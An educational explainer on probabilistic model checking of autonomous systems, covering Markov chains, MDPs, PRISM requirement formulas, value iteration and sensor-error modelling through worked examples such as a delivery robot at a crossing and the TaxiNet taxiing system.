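# Probabilistic model checking of autonomous agents with noisy sensors and other agents

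## What probabilistic model checking computes

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a partly random system is to meet or break a stated requirement. An engineer describes the system as a set of states, assigns probabilities to the moves between them, and writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A program then computes the probability from these. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a 2011 tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, mentions two quantities that can be computed this way, the chance that an airbag fails to deploy when needed and the average time a network protocol takes to deliver a packet.

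Ordinary model checking, the older technique, also searches every state of a model, but it returns only yes or no to questions such as whether two threads can ever hold the same lock at once. That is enough for checking a lock, but it is much less useful for a robot with a camera. Cameras sometimes miss people, so the answer to "can this robot ever hit someone?" is nearly always yes, and people need to know how often it would happen.

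Unlike a test campaign, the calculation covers every behaviour the model allows, including behaviours that would take years to appear on a test track. But it covers only the model, so if the engineer wrote down the wrong probability for a missed detection, the program will compute a wrong answer, however precise the arithmetic.

### A robot at a crossing

The simplest model in the field is the Markov chain. It has a set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a table $P$ in which $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step. Each row of the table adds up to 1. The probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state, and the model includes no choice between actions.

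The following small example recurs throughout. A delivery robot approaches a crossing where a person is standing. The robot takes three readings, each of which independently misses the person with probability 0.1. If any reading detects the person, the robot stops. Otherwise, it drives on and hits the person if they step out.

Suppose to begin with that the person always steps out. The chain then needs six states: the start, one miss, two misses, three misses, stopped, and collision. The probability of any particular path through a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and only one path here ends in a collision:

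$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.001$$

That is one collision in a thousand approaches. Now suppose instead that the person steps out with probability 0.05 and otherwise waits, which adds a seventh state for a robot that has passed without harm. The last factor changes from 1 to 0.05 and the answer drops to 0.00005, or one in twenty thousand. (Much hangs on the word "independently" in both sums. The section on sensor errors returns to it.)

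Usually many paths lead to the state of interest, and the probability of reaching it is the sum of their probabilities. If the chain has loops, there may be infinitely many such paths. Forejt and colleagues give a three-state chain in which each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. The probability of eventually succeeding is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + \dots = 1$.

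### Choices that carry no probability

The 0.05 may come from observations at the crossing, but often there are no observations, or they come from a different crossing. A Markov chain still needs numbers in every row of its table. A Markov decision process (MDP) lets the engineer leave unknown probabilities unspecified.

Formally, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, build an MDP from six ingredients, which they write together as the tuple $(S, \bar{s}, A, \delta, AP, L)$:

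- $S$, the states, of which there are finitely many, and $\bar{s}$, the one in which the system starts;
- $A$, the actions, also finite in number;
- $\delta$, which takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states (it is a partial function, since not every action is available in every state);
- $AP$, a collection of labels, such as "collision", and $L$, which attaches them to states.

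In each step of an MDP, an action is chosen from those available in the current state, and then the next state is drawn at random according to $\delta$. The choice of action is nondeterministic, meaning that the model assigns no probability to it. A Markov chain is the special case in which every state has exactly one available action.

The robot's readings stay the same. The state "three misses" now has two actions: *step out*, which leads to the collision with probability 1, and *wait*, which leads to safe passage with probability 1. The model does not assign probabilities to the choice between them.

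An engineer can use this device to represent several kinds of ignorance or freedom. Forejt and colleagues list an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which concurrent components run, and parts of a system that are unknown or too complicated to model in detail. The choices can also represent the ways a controller may influence the system. The pedestrian is part of an unknown environment, while a robot deciding whether to turn left would be a controller. The mathematics is the same in both cases, which is convenient but can mislead, as explained below.

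A strategy is a rule that resolves every nondeterministic choice. In general, it is a function $\sigma$ from each finite history of the system to a probability distribution over the actions available at the end of that history, so its choices can depend on the past and can be random. A strategy is deterministic if it picks one action with probability 1 after every history, and memoryless if its choices depend only on the current state. This means the true current state, so agents that have only sensor readings need a different model, which has its own section. Other authors call a strategy a policy, scheduler or adversary.

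Until somebody fixes a strategy, an MDP has no probability of failure. The reason is elementary. The probability of a path is a product with one factor per step, and at "three misses" there is no factor to multiply by. Fix a strategy and the gap closes: the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and every event the analyst might ask about gets a single probability. Pick a different strategy and it becomes a different chain, with a different number. What the MDP has by itself is a range, whose ends are

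$$\Pr\nolimits^{\min}(E) = \inf_\sigma \Pr\nolimits^\sigma(E), \qquad \Pr\nolimits^{\max}(E) = \sup_\sigma \Pr\nolimits^\sigma(E)$$

for an event $E$, with the infimum and supremum running over all strategies. When $E$ is something bad, the maximum is the worst-case probability.

The robot's range runs from 0, if the pedestrian waits, to 0.001, if the pedestrian steps out. Stepping out with probability 0.05 is one of infinitely many strategies between these two.

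Filling the gap with a probability of one half assumes that half of all people at this crossing step out in front of robots, and nobody has any evidence for that. The resulting figure of 0.0005 depends on this assumption, even though it looks like a modest compromise because a half favours neither option.

### Finding the maximum by hand

The robot's model has no loops, so a single pass backwards from the collision is enough. The collision has the value 1, and "stopped" and "passed" have the value 0. At "three misses", the action that maximises the collision probability is *step out*, with value 1. At "two misses" the value is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$. At "one miss" it is 0.01, and at the start it is 0.001. Taking the smaller value at "three misses" instead gives 0 there and at every earlier state.

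If a model contains loops, the value of a state can depend on itself. Forejt and colleagues work through an example with four states: *start*, *decide*, *done* and *failed*. The system always moves from *start* to *decide*, where two procedures are available. The safe procedure finishes the task with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and returns to *start* with probability 0.6. The risky procedure finishes the task or fails for good, each with probability 0.5. The problem is to find the highest possible probability of reaching *done*.

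Write $x$ for the value of *start* and $y$ for the value of *decide*. Each state's value must equal the value of its best action, averaged over where that action leads:

$$x = y, \qquad y = \max(0.6x + 0.3,\ 0.5)$$

These are the Bellman equations of the model. Value iteration solves them by starting with $x = y = 0$, substituting those values into the right-hand sides to get new values of $x$ and $y$, and repeating.

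| Round | Safe: 0.6 × old *x* + 0.3 | Risky | New *y* (*decide*) | New *x* (*start*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.696 | 0.66 |

The values rise towards the exact answer, 0.75, which is the solution of $x = 0.6x + 0.3$. The remaining gap in $y$ shrinks by a factor of 0.6 every two rounds but never reaches zero, so a program needs a rule for when to stop. Forejt and colleagues stop at round 23, when every value has changed by less than 0.001 since the previous round. By then $x$ is 0.74849, which is 0.00151 too low. A small change between rounds does not guarantee a small error, and according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular tools had no sound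 stopping rule until about a decade ago. The section on computing the result discusses this problem.

After $n$ rounds, the value of a state in the table is the highest probability of finishing within $n$ steps. This is why the better option at *decide* switches from risky to safe at round 3. The safe procedure is attractive because it often allows another try, but there is no time for one with only one or two steps left.

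If the requirement has a deadline, the best strategy may depend on how many steps have already been taken. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, uses a robot on a six-cell grid as a teaching example. With three steps allowed to reach a goal, the best strategy sends the robot east from one particular cell if it got there after one step, and west if it got there after two.

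Without a deadline, the problem is simpler because a deterministic, memoryless strategy is always enough to attain the minimum or maximum probability of ever reaching a given set of states. The four-state model has only two such strategies. Always choosing the safe procedure finishes the task with probability 0.75, the maximum, and always choosing the risky one finishes it with probability 0.5, the minimum. Under any strategy, the system eventually reaches *done* or *failed*, so the probability of failure ranges from 0.25 to 0.5.

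Trying every memoryless strategy is impractical for all but very small models. With thirty states and two actions in each, there are more than a billion strategies, and real models have thousands or millions of states. Value iteration avoids listing the strategies and instead updates each state's value once per round. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that it is the preferred method in most modern tools because it can handle large models.

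### Verification and synthesis

Verification checks whether a requirement such as "the probability of a collision is at most $p$" holds under *every* strategy, while synthesis looks for *one* strategy under which it holds. For an upper limit on the probability of a bad event, verification compares the maximum probability with $p$. Synthesis compares the minimum with $p$ and returns a strategy that achieves that minimum.

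Suppose the delivery company will accept a collision probability of at most 0.0001 per approach with a person present. The robot fails verification because its maximum collision probability is 0.001. If the engineer had used the Markov chain with the 0.05 probability, the same robot would have passed, with a collision probability of 0.00005. The robot's sensors and brakes are the same in both models, so the results differ only because of what the engineer assumed about the pedestrian.

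Synthesis on the same MDP finds a strategy with a collision probability of zero, in which the person waits. This answers the question correctly but is useless, since the company does not control the person. The trap mentioned above arises because the tuple $(S, \bar{s}, A, \delta, AP, L)$ does not specify who chooses each action, so the engineer has to know this and ask for a maximum or a minimum accordingly.

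Synthesis makes sense when the choices belong to the system being designed. Suppose the pedestrian always steps out again, and the robot decides after two misses whether to drive on or take the third reading. Driving on gives a collision probability of $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the third reading lowers it to 0.001, so the synthesised strategy takes the reading. If the robot and the pedestrian both have open choices in one model, a single minimum or maximum is not enough, and the right model is a stochastic game, which the section on other agents covers.

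In a larger example of strategy synthesis, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, model a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The players roll a die and can choose which fruit to pick only when it shows a basket. The full game has about 22,500 states. The model checker computes that the maximum probability of winning is 0.6314 and returns a strategy that achieves it.

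Volk and colleagues then fix that strategy, which turns the game into a Markov chain, and compute the probability that the players pick all the cherries before the raven comes. It is 0.7726, compared with 0.9121 for a strategy that optimises only for picking cherries. The winning strategy is optimal for the specified requirement but may not be optimal for a similar one.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey of applications over the past twenty-five years, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) describe a clear shift from checking finished designs to synthesis, which generates controllers from a formal statement of what they should do. They find this shift especially marked in robotics and autonomous systems. They also see verification drawing closer to planning and reinforcement learning, which often use MDPs too.

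### Where the method came from, and the tools

MDPs date from the 1950s, when researchers studied them for optimisation problems in operations research. Their use in verification began with randomised programs. By the early 1980s, computer scientists knew that a program that tosses coins can sometimes outperform every deterministic program, and can even solve some problems in distributed computing that no deterministic program can. They also knew that such programs are hard to reason about. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis give this as the motive for the line of work in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995).

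In early work, a randomised program was correct if it met its specification with probability 1. When several processes run concurrently, however, it is not known which will move next, and there is no good reason to assign probabilities to the order. *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) therefore uses a model with two kinds of state, which Courcoubetis and Yannakakis adopt. The next move is random in some states and chosen by a scheduler in the others, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. A concurrent program is correct if it meets its specification with probability 1 under every possible scheduler. The treatment of the pedestrian in the robot example derives from this scheduler, since the analysis leaves the pedestrian's choices open and allows for the worst case.

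It is reasonable to require that an algorithm terminate with probability 1, but a sensor or a network that loses messages cannot meet a requirement that strict. Researchers soon developed probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which a requirement can set any limit on a probability, first for Markov chains and then for MDPs. One motive, according to the 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, was to check the performance and reliability of computer networks. Later work added costs and rewards, so that one can also check expected energy use or expected time, and then extended the methods to models with hidden states, several players or uncertain probabilities.

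Several mature tools can do these computations. PRISM is probably the most widely used, and other programs can read its modelling language. Storm, about ten years old, is known for its speed and can be used from Python. The Modest toolset is a third general-purpose option. PRISM-games extends PRISM to stochastic games. In PRISM's notation, the worst-case question about the delivery robot is `Pmax=? [F "collision"]`, where `F` means "eventually".

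## Writing the requirement and sorting what is unknown

Before computing anything, the engineer writes the safety requirement as a formula, then lists everything unknown about the robot and its surroundings and decides whether to give each item a probability or leave it open. Neither task involves much mathematics, but a careless decision in either can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

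### From a sentence to a formula

A PRISM formula has two parts. The part in square brackets describes a single run of the model and is either true or false of that run. The part in front concerns the probability of the runs for which it is true. For `P<=0.0001 [ ... ]`, PRISM reports whether that probability is at most 0.0001, and for `Pmax=? [ ... ]`, it reports the maximum probability. The brackets can contain `F` for "eventually", `G` for "always", `U` for "until" and `!` for "not".

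| Kind of requirement | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | `P<=0.0001 [ F "collision" ]` | The probability that the robot ever collides is at most 0.0001. |
| Avoidance until a goal | `Pmax=? [ !"hazard" U "goal" ]` | What is the highest probability of getting to the goal without entering the hazard on the way? |
| Step-bounded reachability | `P>=0.8 [ F<=10 "goal" ]` | With probability at least 0.8, the robot gets to the goal within 10 steps. |
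| Expected cost | `R{"steps"}min=? [ F "goal" ]` | What is the lowest expected number of steps to the goal? |
| Several objectives | `multi(Pmax=? [ F "goal" ], P<=0.01 [ F "hazard" ])` | If the robot may enter the hazard with probability at most 0.01, what is the highest probability of getting to the goal? |

In an MDP, the bound in `F<=10` counts transitions of the model, so the time it covers depends on what one transition represents. Ten transitions may take a second if each is a sensor reading, or a day if each is a delivery. The bound can also change the answer considerably. For the grid robot of the previous section, the highest probability of reaching one of its goals is 0.8 within one step, 0.96 within two and 0.99 within three (Kwiatkowska et al.).

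For an expected cost, the engineer assigns a number to each state or action, such as time or battery charge, and the program averages the totals over all runs. PRISM calls these numbers rewards even when they are costs. If the robot has any chance of never reaching the goal, the expected cost of reaching it is infinite, as PRISM's *Property Specification* explains. An infinite answer may therefore mean only that one run in a million gets stuck.

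PCTL, the logic from the previous section, allows one temporal operator inside each `P`, but a whole `P` formula can serve as a label inside another. An engineer can define "safe return" as `P>=0.99 [ F<=10 "base" ]`, meaning that the robot can reach base within 10 steps with probability at least 0.99, and then ask for the probability of always staying in such states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets temporal operators combine freely within one run. `G F "goal"` means that the robot visits the goal infinitely often, and `G ("person" => F "stopped")` means that whenever a person appears, the robot eventually stops. To check an LTL formula, the program builds an automaton that tracks progress through the formula and runs it alongside the model. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the amount of computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but only linearly for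 the simple kinds in the table.

Joining two requirements with "and" is different from setting two objectives. If the grid robot must patrol one cell forever and also avoid the hazard, the single formula `Pmax=? [ (G !"hazard") & (G F "goal1") ]` gives a maximum probability of 0.1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues get about 0.228 when they instead require the robot to avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.7 and separately maximise the probability of patrolling. The second figure is higher because it includes runs that cross the hazard and then patrol, which the single formula excludes.

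The best strategy for the separate objectives has to randomise. Going south from the start avoids the hazard with probability 0.9 and leads to patrolling with probability 0.15. Going east avoids the hazard with probability 0 and leads to patrolling with probability 0.5. Choosing south with probability $\tfrac{7}{9}$ and east with probability $\tfrac{2}{9}$ avoids the hazard with probability exactly 0.7 and leads to patrolling with probability $\tfrac{7}{9} \times 0.15 + \tfrac{2}{9} \times 0.5 \approx 0.228$.

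### How the wording changes the answer

On an MDP, PRISM verifies a plain `P` formula under every strategy, so a lower limit such as `P>=0.8` applies to the minimum probability. Inside `multi`, however, PRISM checks by default whether *some* strategy meets all the limits. The crossing robot fails `P<=0.0001 [ F "collision" ]`, as before, but `multi(P<=0.0001 [ F "collision" ], P>=0.99 [ F "stopped" ])` is true because one strategy is for the pedestrian to wait. An engineer who adds a second requirement this way may not notice the switch from verification to synthesis.

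The collision probability also depends on the starting state. A robot that comes round a corner late may have time for only one or two readings. If the pedestrian always steps out, the probability is 0.001 with three readings, 0.01 with two and 0.1 with one. The formula `filter(max, Pmax=? [ F "collision" ], "start")` returns the highest of these, 0.1. Replacing the first `max` with `avg` gives 0.037. This average weights the three starts equally, so using it means assuming that a third of all approaches leave time for only one reading.

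Equal weights are sometimes reasonable. In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues model a drone that searches a grid of 28 cells for two objects placed at random. They run the model checker once for each of the 378 placements and average the results, which keeps each model to about 200,000 states.

A third question is how much operation the figure covers. If every mission has the same collision probability $p$, and missions are independent, the chance of at least one collision in $n$ missions is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 0.001 per mission, a thousand missions give

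$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.632$$

or about 63%. Even the 0.0001 that the delivery company was willing to accept comes to about 9.5% over a thousand missions, and keeping the total below 1% would take a figure of about 0.00001 per mission. If missions share a cause of failure, such as a lens that stays dirty all day, collisions bunch together. For the same average $p$, that lowers the chance of having at least one but leaves the expected number unchanged.

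Technical standards for safety-critical systems use safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that engineers more often use a continuous-time Markov chain for a rate over a period of time, because its transitions have rates per unit of time. A robot that makes 20 missions an hour, each with a collision probability $p$ of 0.001, has about 0.02 collisions per hour and a 63% chance of at least one collision within 50 hours. If the model lets the robot repeat missions forever, the probability of `F "collision"` is 1 for any $p$ above zero, so the formula needs a time bound.

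### Probabilities under an assumption

An engineer may also want the probability of a collision given that something else has happened. For a Markov chain this conditional probability is a ratio:

$$\Pr(\text{collision} \mid E) = \frac{\Pr(\text{collision and } E)}{\Pr(E)}$$

In the chain where the person steps out with probability 0.05, if $E$ is three missed readings, the conditional probability of a collision is $0.00005 / 0.001 = 0.05$. If $E$ is "the person steps out", the conditional probability is 1, because the person decides only after three misses and so every run in which they step out ends in a collision. If the engineer redraws the chain so that the person decides before the readings, this second probability becomes 0.001. Both chains give the same overall collision probability, 0.00005, so the engineer has to check that the order of events in the model suits the question.

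In an MDP, the strategy affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so dividing the maximum of one by the maximum of the other gives the wrong answer, as Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*. Suppose the model leaves open which of two pedestrians is at the crossing. The early one always steps out and is then hit with probability 0.001. The late one steps out one time in ten, when the robot has had only two readings, and is then hit with probability 0.01. The probability of stepping out and being hit is 0.001 for both. The highest probability of stepping out is 1, so dividing the maxima gives 0.001, but the highest probability of being hit, given that the person steps out, is 0.01.

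Češka and colleagues guess a value $\lambda$ and compute the maximum, over strategies, of $\Pr(\text{collision and } E) - \lambda \Pr(E)$. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the early pedestrian gives $0.001 - 0.005 = -0.004$ and the late one gives $0.001 - 0.0005 = 0.0005$. Since the larger value is positive, the worst-case conditional probability is above 0.005. The program narrows the interval and guesses again. An older method sends every run that can no longer meet the condition back to the start, which gives the right answer but adds loops that value iteration handles poorly. Storm now includes the new method, according to *noDice* (2026). Both methods ignore strategies under which $E$ never happens, because the ratio's denominator would be zero.

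Engineers can also make an assumption about a component. For example, an assume-guarantee statement might be that in any system where the camera has at least a 0.99 probability of working without a fault throughout a mission, the robot has at least a 0.98 probability of avoiding collisions. Such statements let engineers analyse a large system in parts, but someone still has to verify the assumption about the camera.

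### Chance or choice

For the crossing robot, the list of unknowns might look like this.

| Unknown | What a probability requires | What a nondeterministic choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | A miss rate measured in similar conditions, and evidence on whether misses cluster | The camera can miss the person every time |
| Weather | Records of rain and fog on the route | The weather is always the worst for the robot |
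| The pedestrian | Observations of how often people step out | The person steps out whenever that does most harm |
| Order in which the camera and brake software run | Timing measurements from the real computer | The order is always the least favourable |

Leaving all four unknowns open would give a worst-case probability of 1, since the camera could miss every time and the person could always step out. That result is correct for the model but not useful, so at least some of the unknowns need numbers, and each number needs a justification. Where the evidence supports only a range, an interval MDP can use that range, as a later section explains.

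The literature has no fixed rule for whether to model people with probability or nondeterminism. In their 2022 paper, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list the presence of humans, noisy sensors and faulty hardware among the things that probability represents. An earlier chapter by Kwiatkowska and colleagues uses nondeterminism for an adversary whose behaviour is unknown. The choice should depend on the available data. The 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues describes a model of patients with insulin pumps, whose behaviour patterns come from clinical records, and a model of a pharmacy, whose human error rates come from expert estimates. The delivery company has neither records nor expert estimates for the people at its crossing.

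An engineer can also insert a probability by accident. If *step out* and *wait* are both possible in the same state, a PRISM model that begins with the keyword `mdp` leaves the choice open. If the keyword is `dtmc`, for a discrete-time Markov chain, PRISM picks between them with equal probability, and the crossing robot's answer drops to 0.0005, the figure rejected in the previous section. PRISM also uses equal probabilities to choose the order in which separate components run.

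For the weather, the engineer must also decide how often it is chosen. Choosing at every step would allow fog during each reading and sunshine in between, while choosing once at the start keeps the weather fixed for the mission. If the order in which components run is left open, the worst case may include a scheduler that never runs the brake software. The engineer can exclude this by allowing only fair schedulers, under which every component acts infinitely often.

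The drone study shows that the way to model an unknown can depend on the question. Giaquinta and colleagues first analyse a fixed controller and leave the time each action takes as a nondeterministic choice. When they later synthesise a controller, they remove that nondeterminism, because otherwise the controller could also pick convenient action times. They would have preferred a stochastic game, but the available tools could not handle models of that size. In one layout, letting the controller choose when to recharge cuts the expected mission time from 285.8 to 138.0 and raises the probability of success from 0.949 to 0.975.

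The positions of the objects cause a different problem. If they are constants in the model, the best strategy is to fly straight to them, which is no use for a search. Giaquinta and colleagues tried a partially observable MDP, but the prototype tool did not scale. Instead, they assumed that with $k$ objects left and $n$ unexplored cells, the drone finds an object in a new cell with probability $k/n$, because the objects are equally likely to be in any unexplored cell.

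### Checking that the model means what its author intended

A model can satisfy a requirement because of a mistake. If a typo makes the collision state unreachable, the worst-case probability of a collision is 0 and the robot passes. Checking that both the goal and the collision are reachable can catch such mistakes. The property `E [ F "collision" ]` means "there is a path on which the robot eventually collides", and PRISM can display such a path.

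One reachable path to the goal is weak evidence, though. `filter(forall, P>=1 [ F "done" ], "ready")` checks that the robot finishes with probability 1 from every state marked "ready". It also matters whether a label refers to any agent or a particular one. In a PRISM tutorial on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours at a table share forks, somebody eventually eats with probability 1 whenever somebody is hungry, but a particular philosopher may starve. Similarly, a fleet of robots sharing a doorway could pass a check that some waiting robot eventually gets through but fail a check that a particular robot does.

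Deadlocks are states with no outgoing transitions. They often arise when two components must act together and one of them is not ready. In an example from the PRISM manual, two modules try to leave their initial states at the same moment, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. With probability 0.26 exactly one of them succeeds, and then neither can move again. PRISM's *Loading And Building A Model* explains that, by default, PRISM adds a loop from the deadlock state to itself and prints a warning, since the cause may be a modelling error. In a collision analysis, that loop represents a robot standing still for ever, so such an error makes the robot look safer than it is. Checking `E [ F "deadlock" ]` finds a path to the deadlock.

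A robot that never moves satisfies `G !"collision"`. It also satisfies `!"enter" W "clear"`, which requires the robot to stay out of the crossing until the way is clear. `W` means "weak until", so the way may never become clear, whereas `U` would require that it eventually does. Similarly, if "person" means that the camera has detected someone, `G ("person" => F "stopped")` is true when the camera never detects anyone. Researchers call this vacuous satisfaction, and according to *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* it probably points to a problem in the model or in the desired behaviour. Commercial model checkers now look for it routinely. *Bounded Loops* (2026) finds no equivalent test for the hand-written checks that decide whether a language-model agent's work is acceptable, so the same error keeps occurring in them without being noticed.

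The usual remedy is to require progress as well as safety, and the crossing robot's model fails that test. `Pmax=? [ F "passed" ]` gives only 0.001, because the robot stops for good whenever it sees the person and gets across only if it misses them three times. To repair the model, let a stopped robot approach again, and suppose that by then the person has left with probability one half and the robot can cross safely. The worst-case collision probability per delivery, $x$, now satisfies

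$$x = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.5x$$

which gives about 0.002. The robot now completes its delivery with probability of at least 0.998, but its worst-case collision probability is twice the original figure.

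## Building sensor errors into the model

The crossing robot misses a person with probability 0.1 per reading, but cameras don't come with a specified error probability. An engineer can model the camera's reports as a nondeterministic choice, which requires no such probability, or estimate one by running the camera's software on images with known contents and counting the mistakes.

### Letting the sensor report anything

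The older option is to leave the sensor reports open. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses it to check rule-based agents, which are programs that pick actions by applying explicit rules to their current information. Its examples are urban search and rescue, satellites, and a car with adaptive cruise control. Dennis and colleagues go through an agent's program to find every perception that can reach it from outside, and the model checker then tries all combinations of them. The answer is yes or no, because this is ordinary rather than probabilistic model checking.

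A positive result holds for every possible sequence of sensor reports, including those caused by a dirty lens, a loose cable or an attacker who feeds in false images. For the crossing robot, such a check could establish that the robot stops whenever a reading reports a person, but not that it never hits anyone, because the possible sequences include three misses in a row. Dennis and colleagues therefore prove only that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe (the next section deals with choosing actions from beliefs), and leave the physical consequences to a separate analysis.

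Building sensor errors into the model makes the search larger. Ten yes-or-no perceptions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and twenty have more than a million. If each of the ten has a third possible value, the number of combinations rises from 1,024 to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. The search grows further if the agent has a memory, since different sequences of reports can leave it in different states, all of which the model checker has to explore.

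An engineer can shrink the search by adding a hypothesis about the pattern of perceptions. For the crossing robot, the hypothesis that the camera never misses more than two readings in a row would rule out a collision, but no real camera is likely to satisfy it.

### Replacing the camera and network with a table

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, start from measured error rates to get a probability instead of a yes or no. They study an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. A controller then steers left, right or straight on.

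The same position can produce endless different images, depending on light, weather and the state of the camera, and nobody knows how to write all of that down as a model. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave it out and replace the camera and the network together with a single table of probabilities,

$$\alpha(s, \hat{s}) = \Pr(\text{the network reports } \hat{s} \mid \text{the true state is } s).$$

A table needs a finite number of rows, so they sort the distances into five classes and the headings into three. They then run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and count the reports for each true state. The result is a confusion matrix. For the heading it looks like this, with each count divided by its row total in brackets:

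| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

TaxiNet classifies 70% of the headings correctly, but its accuracy varies widely with the true heading. It recognises a left heading 95.7% of the time and a right heading only 51.6% of the time, possibly because of where the camera sits on the aircraft.

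The counts should be divided by the row totals, not the column totals, because the model always specifies the true heading and requires the chance of each report given that heading. Dividing by the column totals gives the chance of each true heading given a report. Of the 4,360 images that TaxiNet reported as "left", only 2,010, or 46%, showed a left heading. That percentage would change if the test set contained more left-heading images, but the row-based figure of 0.957 would not.

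Each row becomes one line of the PRISM model. The line for a right heading, which the model codes as 2, is

```
[] he=2 -> 0.377:(he_est'=0) + 0.107:(he_est'=1) + 0.516:(he_est'=2);
```

where `he` is the true heading, `he_est` is the reported one, and the prime marks a variable's next value. The size of the table depends only on the number of classes. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, and none of that adds a single state to the model.

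Two years earlier, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, also turned a confusion matrix into a Markov chain, for a car passing a pedestrian on a sidewalk. They used the chain to compute how the probability of meeting a safety requirement changes as the classifier produces more misses or false alarms.

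### Two decisions by hand

The TaxiNet model is small enough to trace with a pocket calculator. Its controller sees only the reports and follows a fixed rule:

| Reported position | Reported heading: straight | Reported heading: left | Reported heading: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | Straight on | Turn right | Turn left |
| Left of the line | Turn right | Turn right | Straight on |
| Right of the line | Turn left | Straight on | Turn left |

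The model of the aircraft's movement is equally simple. If an aircraft heading straight turns left or right, it moves one position class to that side and ends up pointing that way. If it is already pointing left and turns left again, it has turned more than 35 degrees, which counts as a heading error. The other error is leaving the taxiway, defined as being more than 8 metres from the centre line. The Markov chain marks either error with the value −1, so the queries for the probability of each error are `P=? [ F he=-1 ]` and `P=? [ F cte=-1 ]`, where `cte` is the distance from the centre line.

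The aircraft starts on the centre line with a straight heading. For an aircraft on the line, the distance matrix gives probabilities of 0.842 for the report "on the line", 0.010 for "left" and 0.148 for "right". The heading probabilities are in the top row of the matrix above. Three combinations of reports lead to a right turn:

$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times 0.675 + 0.010 \times 0.304 \approx 0.266$$

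The same sum for the other actions gives a probability of 0.121 for a left turn and 0.614 for going straight. The controller therefore turns the aircraft 39% of the time even when it is exactly where it should be.

A heading error is possible from the second decision onwards. Suppose that the aircraft has turned right, so that it is now to the right of the line and pointing right. The network reports the position as "on the line" with probability 0.339 and as "left" with probability 0.001, and it reports the heading as "left" with probability 0.107. The probability of another right turn is

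$$0.339 \times 0.107 + 0.001 \times 0.377 + 0.001 \times 0.107 \approx 0.0368.$$

After a left turn, the probability of another left turn is only 0.00004, because TaxiNet is so much better at recognising left headings. Altogether, the chance of a heading error at the second decision is

$$0.266 \times 0.0368 + 0.121 \times 0.00004 \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 0.98%. The aircraft can first leave the taxiway at the third decision, and the same method gives a probability of about 0.91% for that. Nearly all of the risk in both figures comes from drifting to the right. A developer who wants to make this aircraft safer should therefore work on right headings, and the overall accuracy of 70% would not have shown that.

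### Discarding doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also try a run-time guard that checks each image while the system is operating. They use a decision-tree learner to find patterns of activity inside the network that go with large errors. If an image triggers one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. After ten discarded images in a row, the system aborts.

Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass the check. On those, accuracy rises modestly, from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. The probability of the most dangerous mistake, classifying a right heading as "left", falls by more than half, from 0.107 to 0.048. Repeating the hand calculation with the new matrices gives a 0.43% chance of a heading error at the second decision, less than half the original figure.

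All of these probabilities are estimates, and some are based on very few images. The network classified an aircraft slightly left of the line as slightly right of it in 4 of 2,693 images. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.0004 to 0.0038, so the true rate could be more than twice the estimate or less than a third of it.

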